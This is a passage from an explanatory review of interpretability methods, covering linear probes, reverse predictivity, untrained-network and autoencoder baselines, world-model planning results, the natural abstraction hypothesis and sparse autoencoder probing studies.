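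ŷ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ)

The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest output a unit can have, R² is the average of β², and d is the number of units in the layer. R² is larger for targets that change abruptly with the input. With K = 1 and R² = 10, a layer of 100 units has an expected error of at most 0.1, and a layer of 1,000 units at most 0.01. A wide enough random layer therefore makes any such target linearly decodable to any desired accuracy.

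The theorem doesn't establish whether the layers used in practice are wide enough. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, whose representation has 768 numbers, and an untrained network with the same architecture. On drawings of a single face, the untrained network matched the trained one for the face's position, size and skin colour, with R² above 0.85. For the eyes and mouth, it reached at most 0.23, while the trained network scored between 0.67 and 0.99. Random features were enough to recover variables that affect much of the picture, but not small details.

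When a wide network beats a narrow autoencoder, researchers should also probe the untrained network. If the untrained network beats the autoencoder by as much, the lead may come from the architecture and the extra width rather than from training.

### How much of the representation does the concept explain?

Even if training did produce the lead, a linear probe can succeed whether the concept accounts for most of the variation in the activations or almost none. To distinguish these cases, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression in the other direction and predict the activations from the target variables. The score is called *reverse predictivity*:

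R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Wy + m)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here h is the representation, y is the list of target variables, and W and m are the best-fitting weights and offsets. R²_rev is the share of the representation's total variance that the targets explain linearly. If R²_rev is close to 1, the representation is little more than a linear function of the targets, and the researchers call it a *linear world model*.

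Suppose one of the *Pong* encoder's 256 activations equals the ball's coordinate, and the other 255 have the same variance and are unrelated to the ball. A linear probe predicts the ball perfectly, so the ordinary, forward R² is 1. The reverse R² is 1/256, or about 0.004.

Reverse predictivity has a ceiling that depends on the representation, because r independent targets can't explain more variance than its top r principal components contain. In the *Pong* example the ceiling for a single target is also 1/256, so the ball explains as much as any one variable could. If one of the unrelated activations had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the ceiling would rise to 100/355, or 0.28, and the ball would reach only 1% of it. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore report both the raw score and the score as a fraction of the ceiling.

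In a simulation used to check the measure, the two targets are the coordinates of random points in a square. A fixed random map turns each point into 256 numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into a representation. When the network had random weights, about 100 activations were enough for a forward R² close to 1, but the reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

The researchers also trained networks with 1,024 activations to output the coordinates through a linear readout, with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The forward R² was 1.000 in both cases. The reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. They hypothesise that a readout needs large weights to extract a coordinate from a direction in which the activations vary little, so penalising large weights pushes the coordinates into the directions of greatest variance.

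Both networks would therefore have the same R² lead over any given autoencoder, so readers couldn't tell from the lead that the coordinates explained almost all of one representation and only about four-fifths of the other.

### Reverse predictivity in trained image encoders

For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals and probed DINOv3 for the 12 coordinates of their positions. The forward R² was 0.88, which researchers would normally take as good evidence that the network represents the positions. The reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained network. In one of the two drawing styles, the positions explained 0.35 of the attainable share in the trained network and 0.05 in the untrained one.

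Training had made the positions a much larger part of the representation, but more than four-fifths of the variance still had no linear relation to them. The directions that encoded position also carried over to some extent between drawing styles. When a probe trained on one style was applied to the other, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. (These correlations come from a version of the representation that averages over image patches.)

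The raw pixels are a harder baseline to beat. For images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the forward R² was 0.995, the reverse R² was 0.17 and the fraction of the ceiling was 0.42. If the pixel figures cover the same 12 coordinates, DINOv3's training did not make the positions easier to read linearly than they were in the pixels.

On three standard sets of simple images, training often lowered reverse predictivity. The table compares DINOv3 with untrained networks of the same architecture.

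| Image set | Forward R², trained / untrained | Reverse R², trained / untrained | Fraction of ceiling, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On dSprites, the trained network was much better for forward prediction and much worse for reverse prediction. Each image shows one object on a plain background, so simple variables such as the object's position and size explain much of the variation in the pixels. They also explain much of the variation in an untrained network's activations if those activations stay close to the input. On 3D Shapes, raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, so a high reverse R² can reflect the images rather than anything the network learned.

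The comparison also depends on how researchers encode the targets. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained network's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's when angles were given as sines and cosines, but 0.08 higher when every variable was a number on a scale. In four of the six combinations of two encoders and three image sets, the difference had the same sign under all three ways of encoding the targets.

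The result was clearer for photographs. When the targets were 40 labelled attributes of celebrities' faces, two trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for their untrained versions. But better decoding doesn't always come with a larger share of the variance. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward R² on the drawn scenes rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

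Kutluozen and colleagues describe a high reverse score as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. A low score rules out only that kind of organisation, and only for the chosen targets. A network may encode a variable faithfully along a curve, or in a direction where activations vary little, and still score low. They also argue that a low score needn't be a defect, because it is useful for a general-purpose encoder to represent more than any one set of variables.

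### Why a narrow code could score high

Kutluozen and colleagues did not test autoencoders, but their ceiling suggests that a narrow code could score well on reverse predictivity. The ceiling is 1 when there are at least as many independent targets as code units. With one code unit and one target, the forward and reverse R² both equal the squared correlation between the unit and the target.

Suppose a picture consists of one variable with variance 100, such as the position of a large object, and 99 unrelated variables with variance 1. A linear autoencoder with four code units keeps the position and three of the others, so the position explains 100/103 of the code's variance, a reverse R² of 97%. If a trained network encodes the position in one of 256 activations with equal variance, its reverse R² is 0.4%. The forward R² is 1 for both. Measured by reverse R², the autoencoder's code is organised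 around the position much more than the network's representation is, because the object is large and the code is short.

In a similar case from their simulation, the two coordinates explain 25% of the variance in the 256 numbers that the network receives. After a linear projection of those numbers onto two well-chosen directions, the coordinates explain 90% of the variance in the result. The researchers used the true coordinates to choose the directions, so an autoencoder might not find them, but the example shows how much compression alone can change the score.

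A network could therefore beat an autoencoder in a forward comparison and lose to it in a reverse one. For a small object that contributes little to the reconstruction loss, the autoencoder would probably lose both comparisons. To compare how the two models organise information, a researcher should use an autoencoder code and a network representation of equal length, and report the ceiling for each.

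### A concept can be readable by accident

How much of the variance a concept explains does not show whether the network uses that concept. Suppose a network receives the bits a and b and must output 1 only when both are 1. It learns the earlier example's representation, (a, b, ab), and takes its answer from the third unit. A linear probe can still read the exclusive-or as a + b − 2ab, so the network beats the autoencoder by a full bit on a concept that it never uses. The exclusive-or became readable because the task requires the product ab, which a linear probe cannot compute from a and b alone.

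Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy looked for such unused information in language models in their 2021 paper *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples chosen so that a property such as tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still decode the property. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models received as input, rather than from training on the task.

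An autoencoder built on the same word vectors might score just as well as the network, which would reveal that cause. The autoencoder wouldn't reveal the problem in the exclusive-or example, where training on the network's own task made the concept easier to read out.

### Removing or changing the information

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers have to alter the representation. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced a method for this called amnesic probing. They removed grammatical properties from the representations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting missing words. How well a probe could decode a property poorly predicted how much removing it hurt BERT's performance.

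Removal can also produce misleading results. In the example above, the probe's direction is (1, 1, −2). Subtracting each representation's component along it changes the third unit from ab to ab + Y/3, where Y is the exclusive-or. For the four inputs, the unit's values change as follows:

| a | b | Third unit before | Third unit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
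| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the network outputs 1 whenever this unit exceeds 1/2, the removal doesn't change its answers. If the threshold is 1/4, the network now gets two of the four inputs wrong, because the removal damaged the product, which overlaps with the probe's direction. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network was using the exclusive-or. Removing a random direction of the same size is a useful control for general damage, but it wouldn't detect this overlap.

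The removal is also incomplete, because a new linear probe trained on the altered representations still explains about 5% of the variance in the exclusive-or. Amnesic probing therefore trains a new probe after each removal and removes its direction too, until linear probes can no longer detect the property.

Instead of deleting information, researchers can replace it with a different value. In the 2023 paper *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a language model on the moves of Othello games, without showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover from the network's activations which squares were occupied and by which colour. The researchers then edited the activations partway through the network so that the probes' output matched a slightly different board. The network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the edited board, which is much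 stronger evidence than the probe scores that the network uses the board information.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed later that year that linear probes could also recover the board if the labels distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white. They could also change the network's predictions by adding a vector to its activations. Linear probes had struggled earlier partly because of the labels researchers chose, and that choice could also affect any comparison with an autoencoder.

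Yu and colleagues took the same approach in 2026 when they tested steering on judgments of blame, with a direction learned from shuffled labels as an extra control. Such results may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues predict, but haven't tested, that if a probe succeeds on a representation that fails their tests, changing the activations along the probe's direction will work on familiar inputs but less reliably on new ones.

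### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

World models can also be tested through planning, because a planner relies directly on their representations. *LeWorldModel* compares its model, LeWM, with PLDM and DINO-WM. Like LeWM, PLDM learns to predict its own future representations from video, while DINO-WM bases its predictions on the features of a pretrained image encoder. None of the three is an autoencoder, but the comparison shows that a model's probe scores can be a poor guide to how well a planner performs with it.

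In the Two-Room environment, a dot has to pass through a door to reach a target in another room. The planner encodes the current frame and a picture of the goal. For each of 300 action sequences, it uses the world model to predict the resulting representation, then measures the squared distance between that representation and the goal's. It keeps the 30 sequences with the smallest distances, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times.

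Probes for the dot's position reached the same correlations on LeWM and PLDM, to three decimal places. The planning results in the table come from *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), which lists success rates for all three models.

| Model | Linear probe, correlation | MLP probe, correlation | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.824 | 0.999 | 100% |
| PLDM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 97% |
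| LeWM | 0.996 | 1.000 | 87% |

LeWM planned less successfully than PLDM although their probe scores were equal, and the model with the worst linear probe score planned best. Linear readability was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good planning here.

*LeWorldModel* offers two explanations for LeWM's result. The first is that Two-Room may be too simple for one of LeWM's training terms, which pushes the representations towards a normal distribution with equal variance in all 192 directions. If Two-Room can't fill that many directions, the representation could end up poorly structured. The second is that the representation is as informative as PLDM's, and the problem is in the model's predictions or the planning procedure.

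Gao and Xu found some evidence that the predictions are at fault. LeWM predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction into the next, so errors accumulate. When they replaced its predictor with one that estimates the result of several actions directly, success in Two-Room rose from 87% to 98%. But they retrained the encoder along with the new predictor, so the representation may have improved too.

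Linear readability can fall without harming the planner. In Push-T, where the task is to push a T-shaped block into position, the linear probe's correlation for the block's angle fell from 0.902 in LeWM to 0.828 in the new model, but planning success stayed at 96%. The MLP probe's correlation rose slightly, from 0.990 to 0.995. The predictor is also a nonlinear network, so it may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

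*LeWorldModel* also tests the effect of reconstruction directly. Adding an image-reconstruction loss lowered LeWM's success on Push-T from 96% to 86%, although results with the added loss varied considerably between runs. The paper suggests that reconstruction makes the encoder keep visual details that don't matter for control.

### When distances don't follow the concept

The planner in these experiments compares whole representations by distance and never uses a probe, so it needs frames with similar positions to have similar representations. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured whether LeWM meets this requirement.

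One test compared each of many frames with two others, one from the physically closest quarter of frames and one from the farthest quarter. The encoder made an error if it placed the far frame at least as close as the near one. In Two-Room, where physical distance depended only on the dot's position, LeWM made an error in 47.7% of comparisons, while random ordering would give 50%. A linear probe could read the position almost perfectly, yet distances between representations hardly reflected it.

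Both results are possible because a linear probe can give irrelevant directions zero weight, while they still count toward the distance between two representations. Suppose a representation has 192 independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance, and two of them are the dot's coordinates. A linear probe for the coordinates would get an R² of 1. But the squared distance between two frames adds up the squared differences in all 192 activations, so most of it comes from the 190 irrelevant ones. The near-and-far test would give errors in more than 40% of comparisons on this representation.

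The targets' reverse R² would be 2/192, about 1%. LeWM's training term pushes it towards this kind of distribution. In Two-Room, though, the other directions probably contain complicated functions of the dot's position, since little else in the picture changes. Zeng and colleagues also scaled the representations to equal length before measuring distances, which the planner doesn't do, so their error rate doesn't exactly describe the planner's decisions.

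To examine actual decisions, researchers took failed attempts at moving a cube with a robot arm, restored the simulator to the moment of planning, and tried another plan the planner had considered. In one case, the original plan left the cube 10.0 cm from the goal, while the alternative left it 1.5 cm away and succeeded. When LeWM encoded the frames that these plans actually led to, the failed outcome was closer to the goal, with a squared distance of 207 compared with 345 for the successful one. The representation itself ranked the outcomes in the wrong order, even though *LeWorldModel* reports a correlation of 0.997 for a linear probe of the cube's position.

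In another case, the encoder ranked the two outcomes correctly, with distances of 227 for the failure and 81 for the success. But the planner had to rely on predicted representations, which gave distances of 3 for the failure and 55 for the success, so it favoured the plan that failed. Similar failures can therefore come from the encoder or the predictor. These replays are selected examples, and they change the actions instead of the representation, so they don't identify which part of the representation caused the error.

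### Does making the concept more readable help?

Zeng and colleagues also changed LeWM's training so that a small network had to predict the physical state from LeWM's representations of real frames and from the representations it predicted for the future. This directly rewards LeWM for making the state decodable. PhyLatent, their full method, adds further training terms, including some that discourage sensitivity to changes in colour and brightness. The table shows planning success.

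| Environment | LeWM | With state prediction | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 69.7% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| Two-Room | 83.2% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| Reacher | 82.3% | 67.2% | 82.2% |
| Push-T | 84.5% | 82.8% | 85.5% |

These rates come from 600 attempts per model in each environment, but from only one trained model in each case, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

Predicting the state helped in two environments, hurt performance substantially in Reacher, where a two-jointed arm must reach a target, and had little effect in Push-T. The 13-point gain in Two-Room probably didn't come from making the state easier to read. The only state variable there was the dot's position, which a linear probe could already read almost perfectly from LeWM. The extra training may have helped by changing the distances between representations or by improving the predicted representations.

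The full method did improve distances. In Two-Room, PhyLatent reduced the share of near and far frames in the wrong order from 47.7% to 26.7%. It also reduced that share in Reacher, from 47.6% to 33.5%, but planning did not improve there. The predictions for Reacher had hardly improved at the planner's time horizon. LeWM's predictor reversed an ordering that the encoder had got right in 15.5% of comparisons, and PhyLatent's did so in 15.1%.

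## What does it show when the autoencoder does as well?

If a probe reads a concept equally well from the network's representation and the autoencoder's code, the network's training objective probably wasn't necessary to make the concept readable. But this doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

In the 2018 study by Conneau and colleagues, for example, the convolutional translator tied with its autoencoder on tense but scored far higher than its untrained copy. Translation training made tense easier to read, and the tie shows only that training to copy English would have helped about as much. Given the sampling error, translation could still have raised the score by a point more than copying did.

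### Where a tie can come from

The concept may already be explicit in the input, so both encoders only have to preserve it. Researchers can check this by running the same probe on the raw input. The tie on tense probably arose this way, since a plain average of the input word vectors scored higher than either trained network.

Another possibility is that the autoencoder has learned the concept too. Then the raw input and the untrained encoder should both score clearly lower than the two trained networks. In the exclusive-or example, the autoencoder's code would include the exclusive-or itself. Retraining the autoencoder from other starting weights would show whether it reliably learns to encode the exclusive-or.

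The two probes may also do equally well because both are at their ceiling. For example, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, trained speech encoders to match the sentence vectors of either SONAR or an older system, LASER3. They then tested whether the vector nearest to a spoken sentence's was that of its English translation. In four languages, the error rates were all zero except for one of 0.3%. When they added English distractors with a changed name, number or causal relation, SONAR's error rose to 12.3% for French and 24.6% for Russian, and LASER3's rose to 17.5% and 42.1%. Harder examples, fewer training labels or a score based on log loss can similarly separate two probes.

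A network and an autoencoder can tie because both have reached the highest score the test allows, which may be below 100%. If 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe will score about 95%, and a supervised upper bound can help reveal this. They can also tie because both score poorly. The VAE in the Atari benchmark did no better on *Pong* than the majority guess, so a network that also failed to encode the ball would have tied with it.

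Finally, probes may be able to read different parts of the target from the two representations, as in the example with the four quarters of the *Pong* screen. Conditional probing would reveal this. A quicker first check is to compare the probes' errors. If each probe is wrong on 12% of examples and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1.4%. If both are wrong on the same examples, that figure will be close to 12%.

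### The same tie with and without use

Suppose a network receives two random bits, a and b, passes both through its middle layer, and outputs a. An autoencoder's code also contains both bits. A linear probe can recover either bit perfectly from the middle layer or from the code, so the network and the autoencoder tie on both bits. All four probe scores are perfect even though the network's output depends only on a. Detecting that dependence requires an intervention on the network.

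The two representations can also arrange the information differently even when it can be decoded equally well from both. The clearest case comes from a comparison between autoencoders and monkey brains.

### Face variables in an autoencoder and in single neurons

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain, made while two monkeys looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained several models on mirror images of the same kind of photographs and asked whether single units in the models behaved like single neurons.

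Their main model was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose loss multiplies the usual penalty by a number β:

loss = reconstruction error + β × penalty

A larger β pushes the code units to vary independently. The training used no labels, but some units corresponded to variables people recognise, such as age, hairstyle or a smile. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to choose a label for each of the 11 units from 17 options. On average, 32.1% agreed on the same label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% for the clearest unit to 10.9% for the least clear, so only some units were easy to interpret.

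To compare units with neurons, the researchers predicted each neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of a model's units, then used the entropy of the weights to measure how concentrated they were. The entropy is zero if one unit has all the weight, which gives the neuron a high alignment score, and 3 bits if eight units share the weight equally, which gives it a lower score.

The β-VAE scored about as high on alignment as small groups of real neurons did when compared with the full set. It scored higher than every other model, including a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, PCA, two kinds of classifier and a hand-built model of faces. Its score fell sharply when the researchers replaced the individual neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, so the β-VAE matched individual neurons and not just the population as a whole.

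The plain autoencoder did much better when Higgins and colleagues also measured how much linearly decodable information each model shared with the whole population of neurons. It and the β-VAE were the top two models. A linear probe can combine any number of units, so its result doesn't depend on whether one unit or ten carry the variable. But that difference did matter for reconstructing new faces from brain activity. The best reconstructions with the β-VAE required 12 neurons, each matched to one code unit, while those with the plain autoencoder required 30.

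*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) extended the approach to people. Human raters could interpret most of the model's units, and the units predicted brain-scan data well.

These results show that a network can learn human-like variables without labels, by reconstructing its input while being pushed to make its units independent. A tie with an autoencoder therefore needn't mean the concept is trivial. But reconstruction alone produced a weaker match with single neurons, and even the β-VAE captured only some of the ways faces differ. Higgins and colleagues attribute this partly to their small set of photographs.

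### Correctness in a text autoencoder

In an informal study lasting a few days, researchers tested whether SONAR's vectors indicate that a text is correct. Their logistic regression probes distinguished grammatical sentences from shuffled copies with 93% accuracy on held-out examples, and working Python functions from faulty ones with 96%. Accuracy was 76% for sums such as "The result of X + Y is Z", but below chance for subtraction and multiplication. Probes detected illegal chess games only weakly, and on facts about the board, such as whether White still had a queen, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

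The proposed explanation is that valid text is easier to compress and rebuild because it follows regular patterns, so representing whether those patterns hold helps an autoencoder do both. The chess results fit this explanation, because randomly generated games have few familiar patterns. Simpler cues could also explain part of the success. Shuffling a sentence keeps the same words but puts unlikely pairs side by side, and some of the faulty functions contained obvious signs such as a division by zero. The study didn't include an untrained encoder or a word-pair classifier to rule out such cues.

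SONAR is also not a pure autoencoder. Duquenne and colleagues started from the weights of NLLB 1B, a translation model, and continued training on translated sentence pairs in 200 languages with this loss:

loss = translation + 0.1 × distance + 0.01 × denoising

The distance term is the squared distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Only the denoising term, which rewards the network for restoring a corrupted sentence, resembles an autoencoder's objective. The researchers also tried other combinations, all starting from the same translation model:

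| Training loss | Copying (BLEU) | Search error | Search error with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation + copying | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation + 0.1 × denoising | 41.6 | 2.6% | 26.2% |
| Translation + 0.1 × distance | 27.2 | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.4 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

The search task is to find a sentence's English translation by its vector. Adding a full copying loss made copying nearly perfect but moved the vectors of translations further apart, so the search failed on two-thirds of the sentences when distractors were included. That model also trained for half as many steps, because it converged quickly. Duquenne and colleagues write that autoencoding alone is unlikely to teach a network what sentences mean.

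This matters for the correctness study's striking finding that a grammaticality probe trained on English also worked in other languages. The translation and distance terms encourage a shared arrangement across languages, while copying discourages it, so reconstruction probably doesn't explain the transfer. If SONAR were the baseline for a translator, a tie would mostly show that two translators did equally well. Repeating the probes on NLLB 1B, and on an encoder trained from scratch only to copy, would show how much reconstruction contributed.

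### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which gives a reason to expect ties. As quoted in the reference entry *Natural Abstraction*, it combines three claims. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than a full description. For example, predicting how a gas affects its surroundings requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The second claim is that these short summaries are the objects and concepts that people use, and the third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

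A small calculation shows how two objectives can lead to the same summary. Suppose 100 thermometers in a room each report the true temperature t plus an independent error, and that t and the errors all have a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder with one code unit keeps the direction in which the readings vary most, which is their average. The average predicts t with

R² = 1/(1 + 1/100) ≈ 0.99

A linear network can also be trained to predict a 101st thermometer from the other hundred. Its best prediction is a multiple of the same average, so a probe for t gets 0.99 from this network too. Both objectives reward keeping the temperature because it affects many separate readings. Both networks lose almost all of any single thermometer's error, which affects only one reading.

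*Natural Latents* (2025) develops this idea for learners that make the same predictions about what they observe but use different internal variables. It gives conditions that guarantee one learner's variables are a function of the other's, and shows that the guarantee still holds when the conditions are slightly violated. According to the paper, there was already ample empirical evidence for convergence, but no mathematical basis for guaranteeing it.

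On this view, we would expect a translator and an autoencoder to tie. The tie supports the hypothesis best when the raw input and untrained networks score much lower, because then training on two different objectives has made the same concept readable when it wasn't before. The case would be stronger if networks trained on other objectives also reached the same score.

A researcher who wants to know what translation adds can reasonably read the same tie as a null result, because changing the objective had no measurable effect when the data and architecture were held fixed. If a network that only copies its input scores equally well, the result does not support the claim that a network learns grammar because it learns to translate.

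The two readings are compatible, since one concerns what the objectives have in common and the other how they differ. However, supporters of the convergence reading also have to count the results that go against it. The VAE that missed the ball in *Pong*, for example, lost an object that any human player would notice. If supporters count ties as evidence but blame such failures on a poor autoencoder, the ties are weaker evidence. Wentworth allows that a learner's data and needs affect which concepts it uses, so people who have never seen snow may have no concept of it. A useful test would therefore specify in advance which learners should converge on which concepts.

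### Shared architecture and shared data

The more closely an autoencoder baseline matches the network being tested, the weaker their equal performance is as evidence for natural abstractions, because the shared architecture and data could also have caused the similarity.

Tests of a related idea show how serious this problem can be. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, perhaps because they are converging on a shared model of the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested language models with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Untrained models scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared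 architecture and data.

Raw CKA scores can also be misleading. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that even unrelated representations get a positive score, roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the vector length and n the number of inputs. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffle which vector belongs to which input, recalculate the score each time, and count only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produce. After this correction, most of the reported convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but networks trained on images and on text still showed agreement in which inputs were nearest neighbours.

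That remaining agreement is harder to dismiss, but it still includes any effects of shared architecture or data. Shuffling destroys every relation between the two sets of vectors, even one that exists only because two similar networks processed the same inputs, so the shuffled baseline can't correct for those effects.

Similarity between models varied with architecture in two other studies. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three language models with the same type of architecture had higher CKA with each other than with a model of another type, although a nearest-neighbour measure didn't separate the two groups. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compared world models built on different pretrained image encoders. Two were built on transformers, one a masked autoencoder and the other SigLIP, which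 learns from images with captions. Both became more like a reference model during training. The world model built on ResNet, a convolutional network, diverged from those two world models.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a more modest explanation by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because they faced similar pressures in similar environments, and learners might share concepts for the same reason. Such convergence would be real, but it could disappear if the architecture or training changed.

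Researchers can test for this by making the two networks less alike. If the tie persists when the autoencoder has a different architecture, and untrained versions of both networks score much lower, a shared architecture is no longer a good explanation. The effect of shared data is harder to separate from the natural abstraction hypothesis, because any two datasets that depict the same world share its regularities, and natural abstractions are supposed to capture those regularities. The rival explanation therefore has to be some peculiarity of one dataset, which researchers could test by training the two networks on independently collected data.

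Networks with the same architecture and training data can still learn different individual units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that sparse autoencoders differing only in their random starting weights had as few as 30% of their features in common. Linear probes can perform equally well on representations that differ this much, because each probe needs only some weighted sum of the units that predicts the concept.

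## Do sparse autoencoders play the same role?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't serve as an autoencoder baseline because it learns from the activations of the network being studied. Its code re-expresses the network's representation in a form that may be easier to interpret, rather than providing an alternative to it.

### How an SAE works

A single activation in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*: a network represents more features than it has activations by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. For a representation h of n numbers, it works as follows:

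1. The encoder computes m code units, z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and m is much larger than n.
2. The decoder computes ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one code unit.
3. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active units.

Without the penalty, such a wide code could copy its input. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the units with the largest values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned 2,304 activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 code units, with about 160 active at a time in their main comparison.

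For example, suppose two activations represent three features, one active at a time, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the encoder's weights for each unit equal one of these directions, the unit outputs 1 when its own feature is active. When either of the others is active, it computes −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The code therefore has one unit per feature, and the decoder can rebuild both activations exactly. Principal component analysis could only rotate the two activations, and neither resulting component would match a single feature.

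### Why an SAE can't be the control

In the earlier exclusive-or example, the network's representation was (a, b, ab) and the input autoencoder's code was (a, b), so a linear probe could recover 1 more bit about the exclusive-or from the network's representation. An SAE trained on (a, b, ab) would have to preserve the product ab to reconstruct its input accurately. A linear probe could then recover the exclusive-or from the SAE's code too, and the 1-bit difference would disappear. A researcher who used the SAE as the control would wrongly conclude that the network's training had made no difference.

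If an SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, every linear probe on them also has an equivalent on the full code, whatever the network learned. This is because the SAE's decoder is linear. A linear probe on the activations h computes w·h + c, and substituting W_dec z + b_dec for h gives a weighted sum of the code units z, plus a constant.

Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so a probe on the code can do worse than a probe on the activations themselves. If an SAE recovers 85% of the variance in the activations, a concept that accounts for only 1% of the variance may be in the 15% that the SAE misses.

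An SAE might make a concept more convenient to probe. If one unit corresponds to the concept, a probe has much less to learn and may need fewer labels. In a test of that idea, the raw activations are the baseline and the SAE is the method under test.

### SAE codes against raw activations

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations for the last token (word or word piece) of each text. For the SAE probes, they encoded the activations with an SAE, selected the 16 or 128 units whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those units. The baselines were five kinds of probe on the raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP.

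The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. For each dataset, the researchers chose the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

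Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help in harder conditions, so they tested four:

- *Scarce data*: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- *Class imbalance*: between 5% and 95% positive examples.
- *Label noise*: up to half of the training labels flipped.
- *Covariate shift*: eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

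Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average at any level of scarcity or imbalance. Under label noise and covariate shift, validation scores predict test scores poorly, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift. One code unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

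Some early results had looked better for SAEs. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage on a single dataset, using each code unit's largest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that learned how much weight to give each token, and let both the SAE and baseline methods choose between using one token and all of them, the SAEs' share of wins dropped to 8.7%.

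SAE units also helped the researchers find faults in the datasets. One unit activated on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. Logistic regression could also find such errors, but where a vote among three language models overturned the original label, the single SAE unit matched the corrected label considerably more often.

One objection is that using layer 20 for every task was unfair to SAEs, because the researchers chose that layer for the baselines' performance. Suppose the model represents a concept with a few clean features at layer 12, but only weakly across many features at layer 20. At layer 20, a probe on all the raw activations can combine those weak signals, while a probe on 16 code units mostly can't. A fairer test would let each method choose among several layers. The objection is reasonable, but nobody knows how much this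 change would matter, and the researchers also gave the SAEs a slight advantage by using test scores to decide which SAEs and how many units to use.

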